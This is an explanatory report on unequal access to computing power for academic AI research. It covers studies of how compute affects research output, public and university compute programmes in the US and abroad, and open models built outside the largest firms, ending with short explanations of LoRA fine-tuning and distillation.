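Second, they compared the words in abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. They scored each word by how often it appeared in an abstract and how rare it was in the others. Large technology firms used deep learning terms more than universities did, and both firms and top-50 universities mentioned GPUs more than universities ranked 301–500. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about the cost of computation and about older methods, such as support vector machines. A lack of GPUs could explain these differences, but so could a lack of specialists in neural networks.

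Firms gained most after 2016, when training on many chips at once became more common, which is consistent with compute playing a role. Hardware was a much smaller obstacle in 2012, when the University of Toronto team won the contest using two consumer graphics cards. Large companies outside the technology industry could easily have bought such equipment, yet they did not publish more AI papers than predicted. The study is therefore good evidence that deep learning shifted publication towards large technology firms and leading universities, but weak evidence on how much of that shift was due to compute.

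### Cuts in supercomputer time

XSEDE, a public computing programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, provided a more direct test. It gave researchers time on shared supercomputers. A committee of about 60 scientists judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff cut the recommended amounts with a formula. The formula was based only on a project's recommended amount and the share of its funding that came from the foundation.

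Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used these cuts to study 711 projects between 2015 and 2022. Their measure was

share received = time allocated / time recommended

Two projects with the same recommendation and funding could receive different shares because one applied in a busier period. After adjusting for field and starting year, Boudou and McKeon found that a share ten percentage points larger led to about 15% more papers. The share a project received was unrelated to its leader's seniority, institution or earlier publications, as expected if the cuts did not depend on the group's quality.

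Extra time also changed what researchers studied. With ten more percentage points of time, their papers used concepts that other researchers in the programme had studied about 5% less, and each paper covered about 5% more concepts. In their most adventurous papers, researchers moved further into topics new to them. Journal quality and average citations did not change, but each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations. Boudou and McKeon suggest that unfamiliar topics attract less follow-up work, though they cannot rule out that some of the extra papers were weaker.

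The effect on the number of papers is surprisingly large. The average project received 90% of its recommended time, so ten more percentage points is about 11% more compute, but it led to 15% more papers. A threshold could explain this, because a simulation that stops halfway may produce no paper. The sample leaves out almost a third of the original 1,063 projects because Boudou and McKeon could not link any papers to them, but they found no sign that larger cuts made a project more likely to be left out.

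The XSEDE projects were in a different situation from an AI group with four GPUs. The most common fields in the sample were materials research and biophysics. Every project had already won time on a supercomputer, and most of the variation was between 59% and 100% of the recommended amount, less than a twofold difference. The results are good evidence that a moderate shortage of compute reduces and narrows scientific work, but they cannot be extended to a gap of several thousandfold.

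### Computers on campus

Aldighieri and Malpassi studied a much larger change, the arrival of a university's first digital computer. They traced 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities often got their first machine years apart for reasons such as donations. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago waited until 1958, when the manufacturer donated one.

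The two economists also measured how much each subject had relied on manual or mechanical calculation in the early 1940s. They then made three comparisons at once: before and after a computer arrived, between calculation-heavy and other subjects at the same university, and between universities with and without a computer. The second comparison removes any improvement a university made in every subject when its computer arrived, and the third removes any growth in calculation-heavy subjects that happened everywhere.

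Ten years after a university installed a computer, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences published about 15% more papers than other areas, and each paper received about 22% more citations. In the social sciences the figures were 10% and 32%. Researchers often already knew how to solve a problem but could not do the arithmetic. Lewis Fry Richardson, for example, described numerical weather forecasting in 1922, but it became practical only with the computers of the 1950s. A university's own computer mattered more then than it does now, because researchers could seldom use one elsewhere until the late 1960s.

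The evidence is weaker for modern supercomputers. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) compared university departments in eight disciplines, with and without a local machine. It used the best departments in the data to estimate the most that a department could produce with given inputs. A department with an efficiency score of 0.5 produces half of that maximum.

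According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), chemistry departments with a leading supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient. Physics gained less, and computer science, economics and English did not gain. The computer science result comes from a period when few AI researchers needed large machines, so it is weak evidence about the field today.

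Apon and colleagues state that their method cannot test what caused the differences. In their results, history departments were also more efficient at universities with a supercomputer, though few historians use one. The machine may therefore partly have been a sign of a rich or well-run university. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025) notes that the Top 500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, has become a poorer guide to a university's computing capacity, which makes it less useful for this kind of research.

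An earlier study by Apon's team compared universities with their own past records. The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that universities that invested in a Top 500 machine won more grants from the National Science Foundation and published more. The gains disappeared after about two years if the university stopped investing. This comparison removes lasting differences between universities, but a university may buy a supercomputer while it is also hiring more scientists. The short life of the gains is plausible because a campus cluster needs replacing every three to five years. In 2014, a reasonably good cluster cost about $1 million.

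### Cheaper data and better networks

If expensive equipment gives rich institutions an advantage, cheaper research tools should help less wealthy ones. Two studies of earlier technologies support this idea, though neither concerns chips.

The first study is about Landsat, a series of American satellites that has photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. A project that needed six images would have cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

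In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) examined about 24,000 papers that used Landsat. They divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with few good images by 1985, so cheaper access could do little for research on those places. The researchers compared these blocks with well-covered ones, before and after 1995. In the well-covered blocks, the number of papers rose threefold relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Both increases started from a low base, since the average block had only 0.15 papers a year.

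Most of the growth came from authors outside the world's top 50 universities and outside high-income countries, and the differences between these groups and the others were statistically significant. Newcomers to Landsat studied 3,982 places nobody had examined with it before, compared with 1,965 for established users. They also introduced 2.49 new words per abstract, compared with 1.73 for established users. Chinese researchers, for instance, used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan. The evidence on variety is only descriptive because Nagaraj and colleagues did not apply the comparison of blocks to it.

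Once one scientist has bought a satellite image, others can use copies at almost no cost, whereas a GPU running one group's experiment cannot run another's. The Landsat result is therefore a better guide to the possible effects of open datasets or open-weight models than to those of cheaper computing.

The second study is about BITNET, an early network that let academics exchange email and files. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) recorded when American universities joined it and which ones published together in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. The 270 universities formed 36,315 possible pairs, and in an average year only about one pair in 750 published together.

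Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, they became about 40% more likely to publish together. Collaboration did not change when only one had joined, and it did not rise in the years before both were on the network. This is what one would expect if the network caused the increase. But Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they had no independent source of variation in when universities joined, so they could not fully exclude other causes.

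Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal groups by their earlier federal grants. For pairs with one university from the top group and one from the middle, the chance of publishing together rose by 133%, and it rose most when the two were close together. Only the middle group published more papers in total. They suggest that researchers at leading universities ran the expensive equipment while colleagues elsewhere analysed the data. Because the seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, the study can show a change in who published but not an increase in research overall.

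Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found a similar effect on patents. After a university joined BITNET, inventors linked to that university patented substantially more, mostly in new teams, while company inventors without university links did not.

Access to a network helped middle-ranked universities most and did little for the lowest-ranked. A university may need some equipment and skilled staff before it can benefit from a cheaper tool, and the same may be true of GPUs.

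### Random allocation and other tests

None of these studies assigned compute at random. Boudou and McKeon describe the ideal experiment as giving each project a random share of the computing time it needs, and explain that they could not run it. A public programme with more good applicants than machines could come close by holding a lottery among the projects that its reviewers approve. Researchers could then compare winners and losers without adjusting for talent or reputation. To learn about the compute divide, the programme would have to include small colleges and some very large awards, because small awards would show only the effect of a few extra GPUs.

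Some recent events could serve as natural experiments, but each has complications:

- **Cloud credits and GPU grants.** Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. They would need the reviewers' scores and the later work of rejected applicants, which the donor may not release.
- **Export controls.** In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of A100s and H100s to China. If compute matters, Chinese researchers should have lost ground mainly in topics that need many chips. But ChatGPT appeared the next month and changed what researchers everywhere worked on, and smuggling and foreign data centres weakened the controls.
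- **Open-weight models.** When a developer releases a strong model, groups without large clusters should gain most in topics where that model can replace their own pre-training. Such releases reach every university at once, so a study would have to compare topics or levels of equipment rather than places with and without access.

The existing studies also count only papers, citations, patents and collaborations. None tested how much compute a university group would need to train a model that competes with a large firm's.

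## Shared public and university computers

A researcher whose group has only four GPUs can apply for computing hours on a larger shared machine. A government or donor usually pays for the machine, and a university or national laboratory runs it. Reviewers decide how many hours each project gets, which is called its allocation. Because an allocation does not reserve particular chips, each job waits in a queue until enough are free, and a group with plenty of hours left can still wait days to run a large experiment.

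### How ACCESS awards time

ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, is the main programme for American universities. It replaced XSEDE in September 2022 and had served 2,082 institutions by June 2026. It awards time on supercomputers that universities operate and runs none itself. The awards come in four sizes.

| Award | Application | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | an abstract | at any time |
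| Discover | one page | at any time |
| Accelerate | 3–5 pages | at any time, by members of an expert committee |
| Maximize | 10 pages | twice a year, by the full committee |

In the first three types of ACCESS project, researchers receive credits and exchange them for hours on a particular machine, if its operator agrees. They get half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report. A graduate student can lead an Explore or Discover project. According to a presentation by ACCESS (2026), most requests are approved in under 24 hours, so paperwork is a small obstacle for anyone who needs only a little computing.

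The Maximize committee and the formula for cutting its recommendations work much as they did under XSEDE. The formula reduces large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. Applicants who already have a peer-reviewed grant skip a second review of their scientific merit, while those without funding can have only one project. These rules save reviewers' time but make computing easier to get for groups that already have funding.

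In one Maximize round, probably the one in September 2024, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU hours to 90 projects. The average project received 90% of what it requested, and the machines had capacity left over. Four million hours would keep about 460 GPUs busy for a year, or about five per project if every project used GPUs. Few applicants in that round lost much computing time to scarcity, but they had presumably requested amounts they thought the machines could supply.

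### Who uses the American machines

From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities made up 70.8% of the users of XSEDE and ACCESS and used 77.3% of the computing, according to *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024). The larger universities that award mainly master's degrees had about 5% of the users and used about 1% of the computing. Their average user used about a sixth as much computing as the average R1 user.

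These shares do not prove that reviewers favour R1 universities, because those universities also do most of the country's university research. A test for favouritism would have to compare similar applications from different kinds of institution, but usage records include only the people who received computing time.

Use was even more uneven among individuals. In the first 16 months of ACCESS, about 10% of its roughly 11,500 direct users consumed about 90% of the computing. The number of project leaders had stayed level for ten years, while the number of users grew mainly because research groups included more graduate students. But ACCESS now reports twice as many projects and project leaders as XSEDE had.

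Science gateways are websites that run prepared programs on the shared machines. White and colleagues counted 35,185 gateway users in the same 16 months, about three times the number of direct users, although some people may be counted more than once. Gateway users accounted for 3% of the computing. A biologist can use a gateway to predict a protein's structure with a standard tool, but gateways are little help to someone who wants to train a new kind of model.

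AI was also a small part of what these machines did. GPU jobs made up a minor share of their computing in 2023, though that share had tripled in three years.

### The National AI Research Resource

In January 2024, NSF and the White House science office launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It offers time on public computers, as well as services donated by companies, for research and teaching that involve AI.

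CSET added up the peak speeds of the pilot's public machines as of April 2024 and got 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which it equated to about 5,000 H100s. That conversion matches a slower version of the H100. At the usual 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the total is equivalent to about 3,800 H100s.

Most of this capacity was of little use to small groups. The Summit supercomputer provided 87.5% of the total, and it was open only to applicants who needed at least a fifth of the machine. Summit was also due to close in October 2024.

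AI projects could use the machines for only part of the time, too. CSET estimated that the pilot had allocated about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to them. Dividing by the combined peak speed gives

3.2 × 10^24 / (3.77 × 10^18) ≈ 850,000 seconds

or about ten days of all the machines at full speed. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example 15 times, and all the pilot's projects had to share it. The estimate leaves out almost a quarter of the allocated hours, because the pilot had not assigned them to a particular machine.

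By January 2026, Summit was no longer among the machines listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a guide for applicants (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The table converts the listed GPUs into H100-equivalents by peak 16-bit speed.

| GPUs in the pilot, January 2026 | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| A100 | about 900 | about 285 |
| Older or slower types (A40, V100, RTX 5000) | 1,232 | about 150 |
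| Total | about 3,500 | about 1,800 |

On the same measure, this is about half of what the pilot had at launch. Excluding Summit, however, the pilot's capacity had grown nearly fourfold from about 480 H100-equivalents, partly because existing machines joined later. Researchers can also get time on some of these machines through ACCESS, so adding the two programmes' capacities would count some chips twice. The table leaves out a few hundred specialised AI processors.

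A much larger addition came in 2026. In *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), the Texas Advanced Computing Center reports that it has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs running in the first phase of Horizon, an NSF-funded supercomputer. Each Blackwell has more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so this phase adds roughly 9,000–10,000 H100-equivalents. Dan Stanzione, who directs the centre, expects Horizon to support NAIRR users. But it will serve many sciences and replace older NSF machines, so AI researchers will gain much less than its full capacity.

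#### Donated computing

Donated computing time has been less dependable than public machines, and it leaves a university with no hardware when it runs out. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, a cloud company, were still offering capacity, and Anthropic and OpenAI provided access to their models. According to NSF, Voltage Park had promised one million H100 hours, equivalent to 114 chips running for a year.

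#### Applying to the pilot

Applicants to the pilot write proposals of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers read each one. A committee with members from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines. The decision can take three months, and setting up access can take another one to three weeks. Researchers have to finish the work within 12 months.

Reviewers consider whether a team has the experience to use what it requests. Dahan and colleagues list failing to show work at a similar scale as a common mistake. This check protects scarce hours from waste, but a group that has never had more than four GPUs will struggle to prove that it can use 400. The pilot has since added start-up awards of up to three months, decided within two weeks, so newcomers can run tests and base a larger request on the results.

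Courses can also apply. In an example from the guide, 150 students each need a GPU for ten hours a week during a two-week project, which comes to 3,000 GPU hours. Eight GPUs could supply that in about 16 days of constant use. But the university has to provide most of the technical help, so a college without a suitable instructor or teaching assistant may be unable to use the award.

#### From pilot to permanent programme

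*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or about 360 a year. If 360 projects had shared the 1,800 H100-equivalents equally, with nobody else using the machines, each would have had five. That would help a typical academic group considerably, but would not let it do a different kind of research. Actual awards vary widely in size, and this average includes courses.

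The NAIRR pilot was originally due to end in January 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Congress had not authorised a full-scale programme when NSF first sought an organisation to run a lasting version, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with its counterpart in Texas.

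The operations centre will build a single national portal, coordinate the providers, and train and support users. This should help researchers who are entitled to use a supercomputer but don't know how. Its budget of $7 million a year will pay for staff and services, and the chips will have to come from other programmes. Allen and Taufer point out that NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. Both national routes to computing are therefore changing at about the same time.

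### University clusters

Some universities have built sizeable clusters. Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan gave the institute $500 million over 15 years, of which it reportedly set aside $150 million for computing, including engineers' salaries.

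Even there, each user is normally limited to 16 GPUs at once, and each account, which several people may share, is limited to 96. At 40% utilisation, training the 7-billion-parameter model would take about five months on 16 H100s and less than four weeks on 96. The institute's own members have priority. Harvard is considering a second cluster of about the same size for the whole university, which would cost roughly $25 million. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, described demand at Harvard as "essentially infinite".

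The University of Texas at Austin claims the most AI computing power in academia, with more than 5,000 GPUs. But that total, from UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025), includes the Blackwell GPUs in Horizon, which serves researchers across the country. A university that hosts a national machine still benefits from having experienced staff and often a reserved share of the machine's time.

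The University of Illinois will have such a share in Garnet, a system due in mid-2027. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is paying for it with a $334 million grant, according to NCSA (2026), the university's supercomputing centre. The grant is nearly ten times the budget of the NAIRR operations centre. Garnet will be open to researchers around the world, with some time set aside for the Illinois campus.

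Other universities share machines with their state. In Utah, a partnership of the state, the University of Utah, a family foundation and two suppliers is spending $50 million over five years on a system with 264 H200s for researchers and teachers throughout the state, according to *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026). California's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop their own AI network, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The network is mainly meant to replace commercial products such as ChatGPT, so it would probably add little capacity for training models.

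Researchers also get unequal shares of time on campus clusters. At the University of Sydney, six of 657 active users each used more than a million processor hours in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Several Australian institutions give priority to researchers who help pay for the machine. This policy brings in money the university might not otherwise find, but a new lecturer without a grant has to wait behind better-funded colleagues.

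### Comparing the scales

| Who can use it | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic, for one experiment | April 2024 | 4 GPUs |
| Kempner Institute | October 2026 | 1,144 GPUs |
| NAIRR pilot, public machines at launch | April 2024 | about 5,000 H100-equivalents |
| NAIRR pilot, listed GPUs | January 2026 | about 1,800 H100-equivalents |
| Horizon, first phase | July 2026 | 4,000 Blackwell GPUs |
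| OpenAI | December 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents |

By CSET's figure, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 350 times the pilot's capacity at launch 20 months earlier. OpenAI had grown its capacity several times over during those months. At the end of 2024, it had 386,000 H100-equivalents, about 77 times the pilot's launch capacity. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was nearly 1,000 times that of the GPUs in the pilot in January 2026.

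The difference for an individual researcher may be even larger than these ratios. OpenAI can assign a large part of its equipment to one project. The pilot divides a much smaller amount among hundreds of groups, and many of its machines also run simulations for other sciences.

### Rich and poor departments

Spending on computing research is rising fastest at the universities that already spend the most. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of 57 American computing departments that grant doctorates. In the most recent year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed at the 25th and 10th percentiles. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so departments near the bottom could probably afford less than the year before.

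There is a similar gap between states. The median R1 university in the EPSCoR states spends $8.8 million a year less on computing research than the median R1 university elsewhere. About three years of that difference would pay for a cluster like the one Harvard is considering, although these budgets also have to cover salaries, students and other expenses. Researchers in EPSCoR states may find it easier to join a large project as partners than to lead one, because leading requires equipment and administrators that their universities are still trying to acquire.

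Winning grants has also become harder. In the 2025 financial year NSF's total funding held steady, but the agency made about 20% fewer new awards, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A researcher who is turned down for a grant may also find it harder to get computing time from ACCESS, since having a grant helps an application.

NSF's newest programme, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), aims to spread computing more evenly. It offers about $100 million for some ten regional hubs, each serving a state or a group of states. A typical hub will receive $4–12 million over five years. Applicants must explain how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges, and the first applications were due in November 2026.

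NSF will pay for coordination, specialist staff and training, so the programme could relieve the shortage of support staff. It will not pay for chips, storage or cloud services, and each hub has to raise money for these from its universities, state government, companies or donors. According to NSF, the companies that intend to support the hubs include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell, which all sell computing equipment.

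The rules may help well-funded regions most. Applicants must show that they already have the equipment or are acquiring it, and NSF expects to give larger awards to hubs with more resources and more users. A partnership like Utah's could easily meet the equipment requirement. A poor state without a large donor might not be able to apply, though it can request a planning grant or join its neighbours.

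### Programmes in other countries

Britain, Switzerland and the EU have each built a public machine with more computing power than the whole NAIRR pilot had at launch. The GH200 in the table is an Nvidia module whose GPU has about the same peak speed as an H100.

| Programme | Capacity | How users get time |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Research Resource | 5,448 GH200s in Isambard-AI (2025), plus about 1,000 Intel GPUs in Dawn | competitive calls, with a shorter route for small projects |
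| EU: AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by late 2025; the largest European machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 GH200s | separate routes for companies and for science |
| Switzerland: Alps | 10,752 GH200s (2024) | scientific review, with a large share for a national AI programme |
| Canada: national clusters | several university sites; the largest new one, Fir, has 640 H100s (2025) | yearly competition, plus use of spare capacity |
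| India: IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 chips of several kinds (2025) | subsidised rental from private companies |
| China: Peng Cheng Laboratory | 4,096 Huawei chips in Cloud Brain II (2020) | work with the laboratory; many cities also subsidise rented computing |

Britain lets researchers request up to 10,000 GPU hours through its short route, enough to run eight GPUs for seven weeks. The British government plans to increase the AI Research Resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. The EU's AI Factories are meant partly for industry, and start-ups and small companies can apply for up to 50,000 GPU hours through a fast route. University groups have to compete for time in separate calls for scientific projects. JUPITER also runs climate models and other simulations.

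Canada's system is closer to ACCESS. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) puts large requests through a technical and a scientific review, then scales them to fit the available GPUs. Smaller projects don't have to compete, but they use spare capacity and have no guaranteed share. In late 2024 the Canadian government announced a plan to spend up to C$2 billion on AI computing, about half of it on public machines.

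India uses privately owned chips instead of building one large national machine. Companies offer their chips through a government portal, and the state pays part of the price, which brought the average cost to users down to about 65 rupees (75 US cents) per GPU hour in 2025. At that rate, running eight GPUs for a month would cost about $4,300. Start-ups, academics and public bodies can all apply. The arrangement gives India a large pool of chips quickly, but they are spread over many data centres, so the total is not a measure of how large a model one user could train.

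Chinese city governments also subsidise rented computing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 cities offered vouchers, typically worth $140,000–280,000. At $2.12 per hour for each chip, a voucher would rent 8 to 15 H100s for a year. The vouchers were mainly for start-ups, which had trouble getting Nvidia chips, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese universities can use.

Switzerland has about nine million people, yet its Alps supercomputer had more than twice the capacity that the NAIRR pilot had at launch. How its operators allocate time matters as much as its size. In its first year, the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme led by two federal universities, had more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, equivalent to running over 1,100 GPUs all year. Researchers later trained the open language model Apertus there. If the operators had divided those hours equally among 900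 teams, the number the NAIRR pilot has served, each team would have had little more than one GPU for the year.

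## Capable models built outside the largest firms

Apertus took about twice as much computation to train as V3, the model on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Neither developer is a hyperscaler. Cases like these are better evidence of the least equipment a capable model needs than large companies' spending is.

| Model | Release | Builder | Chips in the main run | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
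|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | July 2022 | international research project | 384 A100s | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active parameters | December 2024 | company owned by a hedge fund | 2,048 H800s | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | September 2025 | Swiss public institutions | up to 4,096 GH200s | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 |
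| OLMo 3, 32 billion | November 2025 | non-profit laboratory | up to 1,024 H100s | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The compute figure for Apertus is its developers' own estimate. The others follow from the standard formula.

### Training from scratch on a public machine

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and pays for all the pre-training, but it chooses the data and can publish every step.

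BLOOM was the first well-known attempt outside the largest firms to build a model at the scale of a leading commercial one. More than 1,000 researchers joined the project, which Hugging Face coordinated. The French government gave them time worth roughly €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, and training took about three and a half months. BLOOM used slightly more compute than OpenAI's GPT-3 had two years earlier, but Google's PaLM, released three months before BLOOM, had used about six times as much. In English-language tests at Stanford later that year, BLOOM scored below both GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. Only about 30% of its training text was in English, which probably explains part of the difference.

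Apertus had far more computing power. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million to rent at $2 an hour. At its peak, the run used 38% of the GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer. According to Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that also contributed, Switzerland's national supercomputing centre supplied the computing time and the board that oversees the country's federal universities added funding.

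Engineers had to adapt Alps, a machine built for many kinds of science, to train large language models. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how training speed varied unpredictably until they moved the data to faster storage. They also worked around a bug in the software that controls the GPUs. Failures came every few hours, so they saved the run's progress every 250 steps. When researchers crawled websites to check their current rules on AI training, the traffic looked like an attack and set off alarms at outside internet providers. A university that rents the same number of chips would still need people who can solve such problems.

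The Apertus team used only openly available data and removed pages whose owners had barred AI crawlers by January 2025, even from copies made earlier. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, and the collection covered 1,811 languages in total.

### Why more compute did not produce the better model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares Apertus with the team's own models and with Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

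| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 70.2 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 27.9 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 36.2 | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |

Apertus used about six times as much training compute as OLMo 3 and did worse on every test. Its focus on many languages and its strict data rules may have lowered its scores somewhat, but results from the two OLMo models suggest that training in long reasoning mattered more. The two models have the same number of parameters and trained on similar amounts of text, yet the AIME score rose from 0.9% to 78.1%. Most of that gain probably came from the later stages of training, in which OLMo 3 learned from worked reasoning and then from repeated attempts at problems with checkable answers.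 The first version of Apertus had no comparable training.

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had four million downloads after a year but was still weak on key tasks. Some early users had called it "unusable". Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, told the Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

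### OLMo 3 and the comparison with Grok 4

The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 3, is a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to an open-model project that the institute leads. The institute is much better equipped than an ordinary university department. Its cluster of 1,024 H100s would cost about $41 million, at roughly $40,000 per chip including the network and servers.

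Training and testing the original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on that cluster. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This includes crashes and several trial runs in post-training, so it is more complete than most published figures. But it leaves out the team's earlier work developing its methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The improved version, OLMo 3.1, took another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

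Stanford HAI overstates OLMo 3.1's performance when it says the model matches Grok 4 with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It gives the AIME 2025 mathematics test as an example, but its own chart shows 78.1% for OLMo and 92.7% for Grok 4, so OLMo made three times as many errors. The other three commercial models in the chart scored between 91% and 96%. Qwen 3 is a better comparison, since it has about as many parameters as OLMo 3.1, though it was trained on six times as much text. OLMo 3.1 beat it in mathematics and at following precise instructions, but did worse on advanced science and on one of the harder programming tests.

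Universities have built comparable models with unusual support. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, scored 70.3% on AIME 2025 and slightly beat OLMo 3.1 on general knowledge. A Stanford group trained Marin, which has 32 billion parameters, on TPUs that Google provided. Before post-training, Marin did better than Apertus in mathematics and programming but worse than OLMo 3.

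### DeepSeek's run and DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding the cost of earlier research and experiments. The cost was low partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It therefore does about half as much arithmetic per token as Apertus, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters.

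V3 scored about as well on several standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. DeepSeek then trained V3 further in reasoning to produce R1. The company says this further training cost only $294,000. On AIME 2024, a math exam, R1 scored 79.8% and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 a few weeks before R1 came out.

DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the American export controls of 2022. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, some much slower than the H100, and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. This outside estimate could be far off. If it is roughly right, the V3 training run used 4% of the newer chips, and the servers cost nearly 300 times as much as the run.

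DeepSeek needed its servers for earlier experiments and for serving users as well as for the training run, and it kept them afterward. Its case is therefore good evidence that a company can approach the frontier with a small fraction of a hyperscaler's equipment, but weak evidence that a university could do so with $6 million.

### Adapting an open-weight model

A group that fine-tunes an open-weight model often leaves most of its parameters unchanged. In a common method called LoRA, the group freezes a large matrix of parameters, W, and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

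new matrix = W + B × A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, A and B together contain only 131,072, less than 1% as many. Freezing W saves much memory because training stores extra numbers only for the parameters it adjusts. A 7-billion-parameter model that would need several large chips for full training can then fit on one.

Adapting an existing model is by far the most common way to produce a new one outside the large firms. By December 2026, developers had built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report about Hugging Face's autumn survey of open models. Researchers at EPFL built medical models from Apertus, a public model that the university helped develop. They could also inspect Apertus's training data, whereas Alibaba does not release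 Qwen's.

### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A developer that can run the teacher itself can train the student to copy the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Training then reduces

L = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. L is zero when the two agree completely. The probabilities give the student more information than a single correct token, because they also show which alternatives the teacher considered plausible.

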